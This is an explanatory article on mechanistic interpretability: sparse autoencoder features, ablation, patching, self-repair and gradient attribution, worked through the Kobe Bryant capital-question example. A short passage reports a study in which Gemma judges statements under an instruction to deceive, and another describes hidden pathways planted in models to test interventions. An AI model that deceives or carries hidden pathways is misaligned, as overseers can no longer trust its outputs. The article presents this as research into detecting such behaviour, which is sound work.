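# Features as computational intermediates in language models: attribution and ablation tests of multi-step inference

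## What a feature is, and what it means for one to be an intermediate step

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one piece at a time. Some continuations depend on facts that the text leaves out. For example, to complete the sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", a person would probably recall that Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, place Los Angeles in California, and then name California's capital, Sacramento. A model that outputs "Sacramento" may have gone through similar steps internally, or it may have relied on a looser association between the words in the sentence and the answer. The output is the same either way, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, examine the model's internal activity and change parts of it to see what happens.

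In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) gave the Bryant sentence to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the AI company Anthropic had released that March, and reported internal "features" for several of the unstated steps. Whether such a feature is a step in the computation is a causal question, and understanding what would answer it requires some knowledge of how these models work.

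### From the prompt to the next word

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer computes something from the vector at each token position and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running total, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer $\ell$ does the following to the stream $h$:

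$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}$, moves information between tokens. Without it, the vector at the final word "is" would contain nothing about Bryant. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, associates MLP layers with transforming information and retrieving facts. So for the Bryant prompt, an MLP layer might add something meaning "Lakers" at Bryant's name, attention might carry it to the end of the sentence, and later layers might turn it into a state and then a city.

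After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. To study one particular choice, researchers usually take a logit difference, the score of the answer minus the score of a chosen alternative. Templeton and colleagues used Sacramento minus Albany, because Albany was Sonnet's likeliest alternative among capitals that fit into one token. The difference has a direct meaning in terms of probability $P$:

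$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{Sacramento}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Albany}) = \log\frac{P(\text{Sacramento})}{P(\text{Albany})}$$

A logit difference of 2 would make Sacramento about 7.4 times as probable as Albany. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, which helps separate the choice between the two capitals from producing a city name in general.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

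Some neurons, the individual numbers in the middle of an MLP layer, respond to one recognisable thing, but many don't, so a model may not have a neuron specifically for "California". In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less likely to correspond to single concepts, because nothing in its design singles them out. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices around it to match without changing the model's behaviour.

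The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in networks small enough to draw, including one trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so one feature at full strength looks like its neighbour at about a third of full strength. If features are rarely active at the same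 time, a nonlinear step can filter out most of this interference. Superposition works much better in higher dimensions, because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$.

Superposition does occur in toy networks, but in large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and mixed neurons have other possible causes. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the error is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, although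 nothing here is in superposition. Under either explanation, someone looking for "California" needs to look for a direction that may involve many neurons.

### Rewriting the activity as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes an activity vector $x$ from one place in the model and rewrites it as a sum:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

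Here $b$ is a fixed vector, the bias. Each $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's activation, a non-negative number that measures how strongly the feature is present at this token of the prompt. The error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the sum fails to reproduce. An encoder computes the activations as $f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$, where $w_i$ and $c_i$ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalises both the squared size of the error and the total activation. The activation penalty pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each vector with few features out of a very large dictionary.

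Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activity, leaving up to 35% in the error term, which no feature describes. A study of features alone will miss any part of the model's reasoning that runs through the error term.

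People, or another model, give a feature a name such as "the California feature" by looking at the passages that activate it most and describing what they share. Barez and colleagues use the word "feature" only for structures that are causally relevant to the concept in question, while researchers who work with SAEs more often use it for any entry in the learned dictionary, whatever that entry does. Training an SAE can't show that its entries are causally relevant, because the autoencoder learns only to reproduce $x$ and gets no information about the model's output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, therefore class SAEs on their own as a correlational method.

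### Two-hop questions and four conditions

The simplest question with a hidden step is a two-hop question, which takes two facts to answer, the first supplying the subject of the second. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) uses the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The first fact is that Stevie Wonder sang "Superstition", and the second is who his mother was. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, and the prompt never names him. The Bryant sentence has a longer chain, in which the Lakers, Los Angeles and California can all be bridges. Bryant is not a bridge, because his name is in the prompt. A feature for him may matter a great deal to the answer while doing little more than registering his name in the input.

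A computational intermediate is a feature that earlier steps produce and later steps use on the way to the output. For the California feature this comes to four conditions:

- **Presence.** The feature is active on the prompt.
- **Dependence on the earlier step.** If the earlier step changes, the feature changes. Replace Bryant with someone who played only in New York, and the California feature should weaken or disappear.
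- **Effect on the output.** If the feature changes and the prompt stays the same, the logit difference changes.
- **Mediation.** The earlier step affects the output through the feature. If researchers change the player but hold the California feature at its old value, the answer should move less than it otherwise would.

All the conditions except presence have a long history in statistics. *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* (Baron and Kenny, 1986) required that the cause account for variation in the mediator, that the mediator account for variation in the outcome, and that the direct relation between cause and outcome shrink once the analysis controls for the mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this kind of analysis to components of language models. It gave the example of a drug that affects a patient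 both directly and by leading the patient to take aspirin. The part of the effect that runs through the aspirin is the indirect effect. Psychologists mostly have to estimate such effects from observed variation, but in a neural network an experimenter can test the conditions by setting the variable and rerunning the computation.

Mediation is a separate condition because the other three can all hold with hardly any of it. Suppose the words "capital of the state" were enough to push the California feature to an activation of 8, and Bryant's name raised it to 9. The feature would be present, it would depend on Bryant, and setting it to zero might well change the answer. But the player's name accounts for only one of the nine units, so most of what the model does differently for Bryant than for a New York player would have to come through some other path. Complete mediation, where holding the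 feature fixed removes the whole effect of the player's name, would also be surprising. Baron and Kenny took a remaining direct effect as a sign of several mediators, and thought this the normal case in psychology. In a language model, the remaining effect could come from a second feature with much the same content, something in the error term, or a shortcut from question to answer that bypasses the bridge entity.

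### Representing something without using it

A network can represent a quantity without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network for adding numbers in which one location encodes the sum of two inputs perfectly but plays no part in producing the output. In a simpler version, three units carry the inputs to an output that adds them, and a fourth unit holds the sum of the first two inputs but connects to the output with a weight of zero. The fourth unit holds the correct partial sum for every possible input, but changing its value has no effect on the output. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the fourth unit holds 3, and setting it to 50 leaves the output at 6.

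Trained models aren't designed with such clean dead ends, but they can contain something close to them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, as it judged factual statements True or False under an instruction to deceive. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects truth-related information in the model's activity. They then ranked SAE features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction lined up with the probe, and by how sensitive the logit difference between True and False was to the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The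 probe-only features therefore had some effect, so in a real model the difference between representing information and using it seems to be a matter of degree. The experiment covers only one layer of one model, on a task with two possible answers.

A probe's accuracy can mislead in either direction about whether activity affects a model's prediction. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. At some places in the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately, but replacing the activity there no longer affected the prediction. In middle layers, replacing the activity flipped predictions even where a probe recovered little about the count.

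### What a readout, an ablation and a swap can each establish

A simple readout of the Bryant prompt shows only which features are active. If a second readout, on an altered question, shows that the California feature vanishes when a New York player replaces Bryant, then the feature depends on that part of the question. The output might still not depend on the feature, just as the adding network's output doesn't depend on its spare unit.

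An ablation, which sets the feature's activation to zero during a run, tests whether the feature affects the output. It doesn't show where the activation came from or what the feature was doing. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance, which an ablation can show, from causal role. In the California case, removing the feature might lower the score for Sacramento because a later step looks up the capital of whichever state is represented, or because the feature directly raises the scores of words that go with California, including Sacramento. Only the first is the inference a person would make. A small effect is also ambiguous, since later parts of a model sometimes compensate for what was removed.

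Swapping one intermediate for another gives a more specific prediction than suppressing it alone. If Texas replaces California, a model that looks up capitals should answer Austin, whereas simply damaging the computation gives no reason to expect Austin in particular. The method's formal precursor is the interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues describe, again using a network that adds. Suppose the network computes 1 + 2 + 3 by first storing 1 + 2 at some location. If we replace the stored value with the one from the same location when the network adds 4, 5 and 6, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs, the location functions as the partial sum.

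How much a swap establishes depends on where the inserted value comes from. If researchers copy it from a run on a second question, the model's own earlier steps produced it, and an answer that changes to match is evidence for all four conditions, though this treats the whole question as the earlier step. To show that the Lakers feature itself feeds the California feature, they would have to ablate the Lakers feature and measure the California feature. If they choose the inserted value by hand, the swap shows that later steps respond to the feature's content, but not that earlier steps would ever set the feature that way. Neither kind of swap measures the size of any shortcut. To measure that, researchers have to change the question, hold the feature at its old value, and record how far the answer still moves.

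## Ablation: removing a feature and measuring the change

Researchers can test whether the California feature contributes to the answer "Sacramento" by running the model on the Bryant prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature switched off at a single token. The two runs are identical up to the point of the change, so any difference in the output must come from the removal. Interpreting that difference is harder, because the network can respond to the removal in ways that hide or exaggerate the feature's role.

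### The procedure

A single feature ablation has five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Record the logit difference $L$ and the residual stream vector $x$ at the chosen layer and token.
2. Encode $x$ with the sparse autoencoder to get the activation of every feature, including $f_j(x)$ for California.
3. Set California's activation to zero, keep all the others, and rebuild the vector from its features. Then add back the error term.
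4. Put the altered vector in place of $x$ and run the later layers.
5. Subtract the new logit difference from the old one.

Since the other features and the error term stay as they were, steps 2 and 3 amount to one subtraction:

$$\tilde{x} = x - f_j(x)\, d_j, \qquad \mathrm{effect}_j = L(x) - L(\tilde{x})$$

A positive effect means that the feature raised Sacramento's logit relative to Albany's. If the logit difference fell from 3 to 1.8, the effect would be 1.2, and the odds of Sacramento against Albany would drop from about 20:1 to about 6:1. Researchers ablate several features at once, as Tiwari and colleagues did, by subtracting the sum of the features' contributions.

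Researchers have to keep the error term when they ablate a feature. If they passed the later layers only the activations rebuilt from the features, they would remove the error term along with the California feature, and they couldn't tell which removal had changed the answer.

The ablation covers only one token position, so if the California feature is also active at the next token, later attention layers can still read it there. Each active feature at each position needs its own run, so 300 features at each of 15 tokens would take 4,500 runs. Templeton and colleagues therefore often used a gradient-based estimate, which takes less compute, to decide which features to ablate.

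The measured effect of an ablation also depends on the choice of output measure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favor the logit difference because what each layer adds to the residual stream affects the logits almost linearly. Probabilities respond less evenly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But a logit difference can shrink because Sacramento's logit fell or because Albany's rose, and general damage to the model tends to bring all logits closer together. The two logits are therefore worth checking separately before concluding that a feature supports the answer.

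### What to put in the feature's place

A neuron or attention head may never output zero on real text, so setting it to zero can disturb later layers in ways that have little to do with its function. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception to this concern for sparse autoencoder features, whose default value is zero. Setting the California feature to zero therefore roughly shows what the model would do if the feature were absent at that token.

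In a mean ablation, researchers replace the feature's activation with its average over a set of prompts instead of with zero. This measures how much the output depends on the difference between the activation on this prompt and the average. Suppose a feature for capitals has an activation of 5 on every prompt in a set of questions about capitals. Setting it to zero might ruin the answer, but replacing it with its mean would change nothing, because the mean is also 5. These results are compatible because the model can rely on the feature to answer even if the feature's level doesn't help determine which capital it gives.

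A resample ablation replaces the feature's activation with its value on a randomly chosen prompt, which shows whether the output depends on having the value from the original prompt. A counterfactual ablation takes the value from a deliberately chosen prompt, such as the same question about a New York player, and shows how much of the difference between the model's outputs on the two questions depends on the feature.

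Any replacement value can do two kinds of damage, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that the model was using. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers treat the prompt like a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To separate the two, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that harms the model's predictions least. This constant holds no information about the particular prompt, so any extra damage from a zero, mean or resampled value must come from spoofing.

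They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task where it must work out which of two named people receives something. For the median component, ablating with the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured by the usual methods was therefore spoofing. But these components were attention heads and MLP layers, and the problem should be smaller for features that are normally at zero.

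### Steering, patching and the difference between necessary and sufficient

Steering uses the same method as ablation, with a different change to the feature. Templeton and colleagues again split the vector into features and error, changed one feature and kept the error. But they made the change at every token, and usually had to set the feature to a value outside its observed range. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering shows what later layers do when a feature is very strong, often on prompts where it would normally be inactive, while ablation tests the activation that actually occurred on one prompt.

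In activation patching, researchers copy activity from a run on another prompt into the run they are studying. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over ablation in most situations because the second prompt determines what is being tested. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", activity from "The Louvre is in" helps locate where the model handles the landmark, while activity from an Italian version of the sentence helps locate where it represents the language. Removing the activity would disturb both. Patching probably has less of an advantage for a feature that represents one concept, because such a feature is already more specific than a whole layer's output. Swaps between bridge entities, such as Texas for California, are a form of patching when the inserted value comes from another run.

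If ablating a feature lowers the logit difference, the answer depends on that feature at that token and layer, on that prompt. The feature is necessary in that limited sense. To test whether it is also sufficient, researchers start from a prompt that doesn't lead to the answer and insert the feature.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the two words together raises the score of "Prize". Disrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the prediction. If the prompt is random words, restoring the neuron's output brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output doesn't, because the neuron must also detect "Peace".

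Ablation effects also don't show the order in which features act. In this example, the head and the neuron look equally necessary, although the head feeds the neuron. The features that Templeton and colleagues ablated in Claude 3 Sonnet all came from one layer, where none of them can be an input to another. Even across layers, feature A might affect the output through feature B, or it might affect the output directly while B responds to A and adjusts the strength of the signal. Path patching can distinguish these arrangements, unlike ordinary patching, because it changes only what one component sends to another.

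### Redundant features

Ablation results are hardest to interpret when an important feature appears to do nothing. Suppose two features have activations $a$ and $b$, both equal to 1, and the logit difference is $4\max(a,b)$, which is 4. If researchers remove only the first feature, the logit difference is still $4\max(0,1)=4$, so the measured effect is zero. The same happens if they remove only the second. Someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that neither mattered, but removing both lowers the logit difference to 0, an effect of 4.

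Mueller takes the philosophical version of this problem from Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. Removing just one throw would therefore not have kept the bottle from breaking, yet it would be strange to say that neither throw broke it.

Two other arrangements show how much the result depends on the way features combine. Both start from the same activations and logit difference of 4.

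| Logit difference | Effect of removing one feature | Effect of removing both | Gain from restoring one after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4\max(a,b)$ | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $4\min(a,b)$ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| $2a+2b$ | 2 | 4 | 2 |

These correspond to what *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls OR, AND and ADDER gates. The paper proves that experiments which disrupt a working run can't recover a complete OR gate, and experiments which restore a disrupted run can't recover a complete AND gate, so a search needs both. Single effects can also overstate a contribution. In the AND row, they add up to 8, although the whole logit difference is only 4.

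Joint ablation addresses this problem directly, but the number of combinations grows fast. Three hundred active features form 44,850 pairs, and including triples or more than one token adds many more combinations. Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time, and experiments that also inject a feature where it is normally inactive. Injection would find either feature in the OR example, since each alone can raise the logit difference to 4.

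It is less clear how often features are fully redundant. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous, interchangeable causes in a large language model. Effects usually add up at least partly, so removing one cause still changes the output somewhat. But partial redundancy can still make ablation results misleading. If $b$ were 0.8 in the first example, removing the stronger feature would lower the logit difference by only 0.8, a fifth of the drop from removing both.

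### Preemption and self-repair

In a second version of the story, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. Philosophers call this preemption. A network has the same structure when a backup component takes over only if another component fails. Removing the main component then changes the output less than it would without the backup, or not at all if the backup is perfect. Removing only the backup has no effect in either case.

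Preemption is easier to investigate than simultaneous redundancy because researchers can start from a component they already know about. They can ablate it, leave it ablated, and look for other components that now affect the output. These components explain how the model still answers after the ablation, but they may not have contributed to the original answer, so finding them doesn't show that they were intermediate steps in it.

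Language models do have backups that can partly compensate for an ablated layer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts, then compared the direct and total effects. The direct effect is the change in the top token's logit when every later layer keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when later layers recompute their outputs. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. After the loss of an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

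Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar behaviour when they ablated single attention heads on general text. In one of their examples, a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2 because self-repair restores the other 0.3.

They estimate that perhaps 30% of self-repair comes from rescaling, which hardly counts as a backup. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a component usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The new logit is $(15-0.5)\times 1.02 = 14.79$, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rescaling affects a logit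 difference less, because the difference is usually smaller than the logits themselves. With a difference of 3, the same removal gives $(3-0.5)\times 1.02 = 2.55$, a drop of 0.45.

Self-repair is usually partial, so averaging ablation effects over many prompts still tends to reveal important components. Results from single prompts are less reliable. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the model did better without the head. A small ablation effect on one sentence about Kobe Bryant would therefore be weak evidence that a feature was unimportant.

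Holding later components at their original outputs during the ablation prevents them from compensating, but holding all of them also blocks the intermediate's effect on later computation. If the California feature matters because later layers use it to look up a capital, those layers must be able to respond to its removal. Researchers can instead freeze only the components they suspect are backups, but they need some idea of where those are. Both studies concern layers and attention heads, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers also rebuild a missing feature.

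### When dependence does not carry through

Removing the Lakers feature need not change the answer, even if the Lakers feature affects the California feature and the California feature affects the answer. Mueller warns against assuming otherwise, using another of Hall's examples. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

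Removing a component can leave the output unchanged when its effects cancel. Suppose component $B$ copies component $A$, $A$ is 1, and the logit difference is $4 + 3B - 3A$. Removing $B$ alone lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1. Removing $A$ also removes $B$, so the logit difference stays at 4. A researcher who kept only components whose removal changed the output would discard $A$, even though it is the only source of $B$.

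In response, Mueller measures some effects locally, by ablating $A$ and recording $B$. He tried this on Pythia-70M, a very small open model, after an earlier analysis had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists but hadn't found where it came from. He found the earlier steps by measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on the output logits. Features for particular numbers fed into features for sequences of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences. The method also picked up features for a citation format, which probably reflected the sample of text more than the way the model counts. An account of the computation that included every local effect would be too long to read, so Mueller recommends using varied prompts, which make incidental features less likely to look important.

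### Activity outside the normal range

Ablation can also create activity that the model would never produce on its own. If the Lakers and Los Angeles features are active but the California feature is missing, later layers may receive a combination that never occurred in training. A drop in the logit difference could then come from later layers handling this combination poorly, as well as from the loss of the California feature.

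Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a simple geometric example of how an intervention can produce an unusual vector. Suppose normal activity fills a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They also measured such shifts in trained networks, including when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the original vector. Keeping the error term avoids the shift caused by reconstruction, but removing a feature can still produce an unusual vector.

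Some shifts are harmless because later layers are unaffected by changes in that direction. Others activate pathways that play no part in normal processing. Grant and colleagues propose, as a first step, training certain interventions to stay closer to normal activity. But distance from normal activity alone is a poor guide to which shifts are harmful. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushed later activity out of its normal range. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which interventions had produced the expected answer through them.

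In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from normal activity did worse than chance at identifying cases where the decision depended on abnormal activity. Liu and Chen used a better test, in which they forced each later neuron back into the range it shows on normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well when individual neurons had left their ranges, but was unreliable when only their combination was abnormal.

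In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did so in one grammar task, under interventions that Liu and Chen designed to avoid the model's main signal. All of these experiments inserted activity to produce a particular answer, so they are weaker evidence about ablation, where the concern is that unusual activity makes an answer fail.

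Comparing an ablation with the removal of control features helps separate a specific effect from general disruption. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports that removing nine selected features together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing equally large sets with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) made a similar comparison for single features in Google's Gemma-2-2B, and removing the chosen features did more damage than removing their controls, even when activations were weak. Such matching largely rules out the size of the disturbance as an explanation. However, removing an intermediate feature, such as California in an inference from Los Angeles to Sacramento, might leave an unusual combination of features, and removing the controls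 might not leave one that is equally unusual.

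## Attribution: estimating an ablation from a gradient

Attribution estimates the effect of ablating each feature at each token of a prompt, using one run and one gradient calculation. Ablating 300 features at each of 15 tokens one at a time would take 4,500 runs. The estimate assumes that the logit difference would keep changing at its current rate as a feature's activation was reduced to zero. If the rate changes, the estimate can be far off.

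### The formula

A gradient is a list of slopes. Let $g = \nabla_x L(x)$ be the gradient of the logit difference $L$ with respect to the residual stream vector $x$ at one layer and token. Each entry of $g$ is the rate at which $L$ would change if the matching entry of $x$ rose slightly. For a small change $\delta$ to the whole vector, these effects add up to a dot product:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta$$

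This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at the current point. Ablating the California feature subtracts $f_j(x)\,d_j$ from the vector, so $\delta = -f_j(x)\,d_j$. Putting this into the definition of an ablation's effect gives the attribution formula:

$$\mathrm{effect}_j = L(x) - L\big(x - f_j(x)\,d_j\big) \approx f_j(x)\,(g\cdot d_j) = \mathrm{attr}_j$$

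The dot product $g\cdot d_j$ is the slope of the logit difference along the feature's decoder direction. If each extra unit of the California feature's activation raises the logit difference by 0.3 and the activation is 4, the feature's attribution is $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$.

Software computes $g$ by backpropagation, the same procedure that supplies gradients during training. One backward pass from the logit difference through the layers gives the gradient at every token position. Since $g$ doesn't depend on which feature we want to test, each score then takes only a dot product and a multiplication, whereas ablation requires running each altered vector through the later layers separately. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so scoring all 4,500 cases, including the initial forward pass, takes about as much as three ordinary runs.

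The attribution of a group of features is the sum of their separate attributions, and $g\cdot\varepsilon(x)$ estimates the effect of removing the error term. But a sum of separate scores can't capture interactions, such as when two features matter only in combination.

### Attribution patching and the choice of baseline

The method comes from attribution patching, which Nanda (2023) presented in *Attribution Patching* as a fast approximation to activation patching. The original version uses two prompts that differ in one detail. It multiplies the difference in a component's activity between the two prompts by the gradient from one of them, so it needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimated that for GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, this would be about 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every position. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit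 Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used the same approximation to score the connections between components.

For a feature with activation $f_j(x)$ on the original prompt and $f_j(x')$ on the second one, the estimated change in the logit difference is

$$\big(f_j(x') - f_j(x)\big)\,(g\cdot d_j)$$

Templeton and colleagues replaced $f_j(x')$ with zero, which gives the formula for ablation apart from the sign. Scores computed with the two baselines measure different effects, just as zero and counterfactual ablations do. A feature for capitals that is equally active on the Bryant prompt and on one about a New York player scores zero when the second prompt is the baseline. A New York feature that is inactive on the Bryant prompt always scores zero with a zero baseline, but it can get a large score with the second prompt as the baseline, because patching would switch it on.

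In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used both baselines on Pythia-70M. To study how the model matches verbs to subjects, they compared pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". When they had only one input, they used zero as the baseline. They scored features and error terms in every layer and kept those whose estimated effects passed a threshold. Fewer than 100 of these accounted for most of the model's performance on the verb task, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) adapted the approach to study how models learn a task from examples in the prompt.

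### When a straight line misses the effect

Suppose the logit difference depends on one feature's activation $a$ as $L(a) = 6a/(1+a)$, and $a$ is 2. The logit difference is then 4, and ablating the feature lowers it to 0, so the true effect is 4. The slope is $6/(1+a)^2$, which is about 0.67 at $a=2$. Attribution multiplies the slope by the activation and gives 1.33, a third of the true effect.

Most of the feature's effect comes from the range between 0 and 1, where the curve is steep. At 2, the curve has flattened, and the gradient reflects only the flat part. This flattening is called saturation, and it can also cause attribution to rank features in the wrong order. If the activation were 5, the true effect would rise to 5, but the attribution would fall to 0.83.

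For other curves, attribution can overestimate the effect of ablation or get its sign wrong. If the logit difference were $a^2$ and $a$ were 2, ablation would lower it by 4, but attribution would give 8. If the logit difference were $4a-a^2$ and $a$ were 3, ablation would lower it by 3, but attribution would give −6.

Wrong signs seem fairly rare in practice. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared the estimates with real ablations of single features in four models. When an ablation had any effect, the estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, far more often than a prediction based on correlations. When they steered the models with steps as large as a feature's highest observed activation, the estimate still nearly always had the right sign. At five times that size, the real response differed from the estimate by more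 than half in most cases.

Attribution can also fail for large changes because a transformer rescales the final vector before computing its logits. Doubling or halving the whole vector barely changes the logits, so the gradient along the vector is close to zero. Attribution would therefore estimate that deleting the whole vector has almost no effect, although deleting it would destroy the answer. This affects a single feature much less, because one feature among hundreds is usually a small part of the vector and points in a different direction. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that attribution approximated the effects of patching attention heads well, but did badly for whole residual stream vectors and for the first MLP layer. Marks and colleagues similarly found that the estimates for features were generally accurate, but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream.

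### Saturated attention

Attention is a common source of saturation. An attention head gives each earlier token a score by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from the earlier one. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If only one token's score $s$ changes, its weight follows the S-shaped curve $1/(1+e^{-s})$, with $s$ measured relative to the other tokens. The curve is nearly flat when the weight is close to 0 or 1.

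Suppose a head at the end of the Bryant sentence attends to Bryant's name with $s=5$, a weight of 0.993. Removing a feature at the name lowers $s$ to −1 and the weight to 0.269, a change of 0.724. The slope at $s=5$ is only 0.0066, so the linear estimate of the effect of this drop of 6 is 0.04, about 18 times too small. A feature that mainly attracts attention to its token could therefore look unimportant.

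In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found many misses of this kind among queries and keys in Pythia-12B. Their corrected method, AtP*, computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. In the example, it would multiply the actual change of 0.724 in the attention weight by the slope of the logit difference with respect to that weight. Doing this for every query and key takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

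AtP* also addresses cancellation. Suppose a component directly raises the logit difference by 1.0 and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the linear estimate overstates the second path by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues recompute the estimate with the gradient blocked through one layer at a time, then average the absolute values. When they block the layer that carries the negative effect, the estimate rises to 1.0, which raises the average enough that the component no longer looks negligible. This requires one backward pass per layer, and the average doesn't show whether the component helps or hurts the answer.

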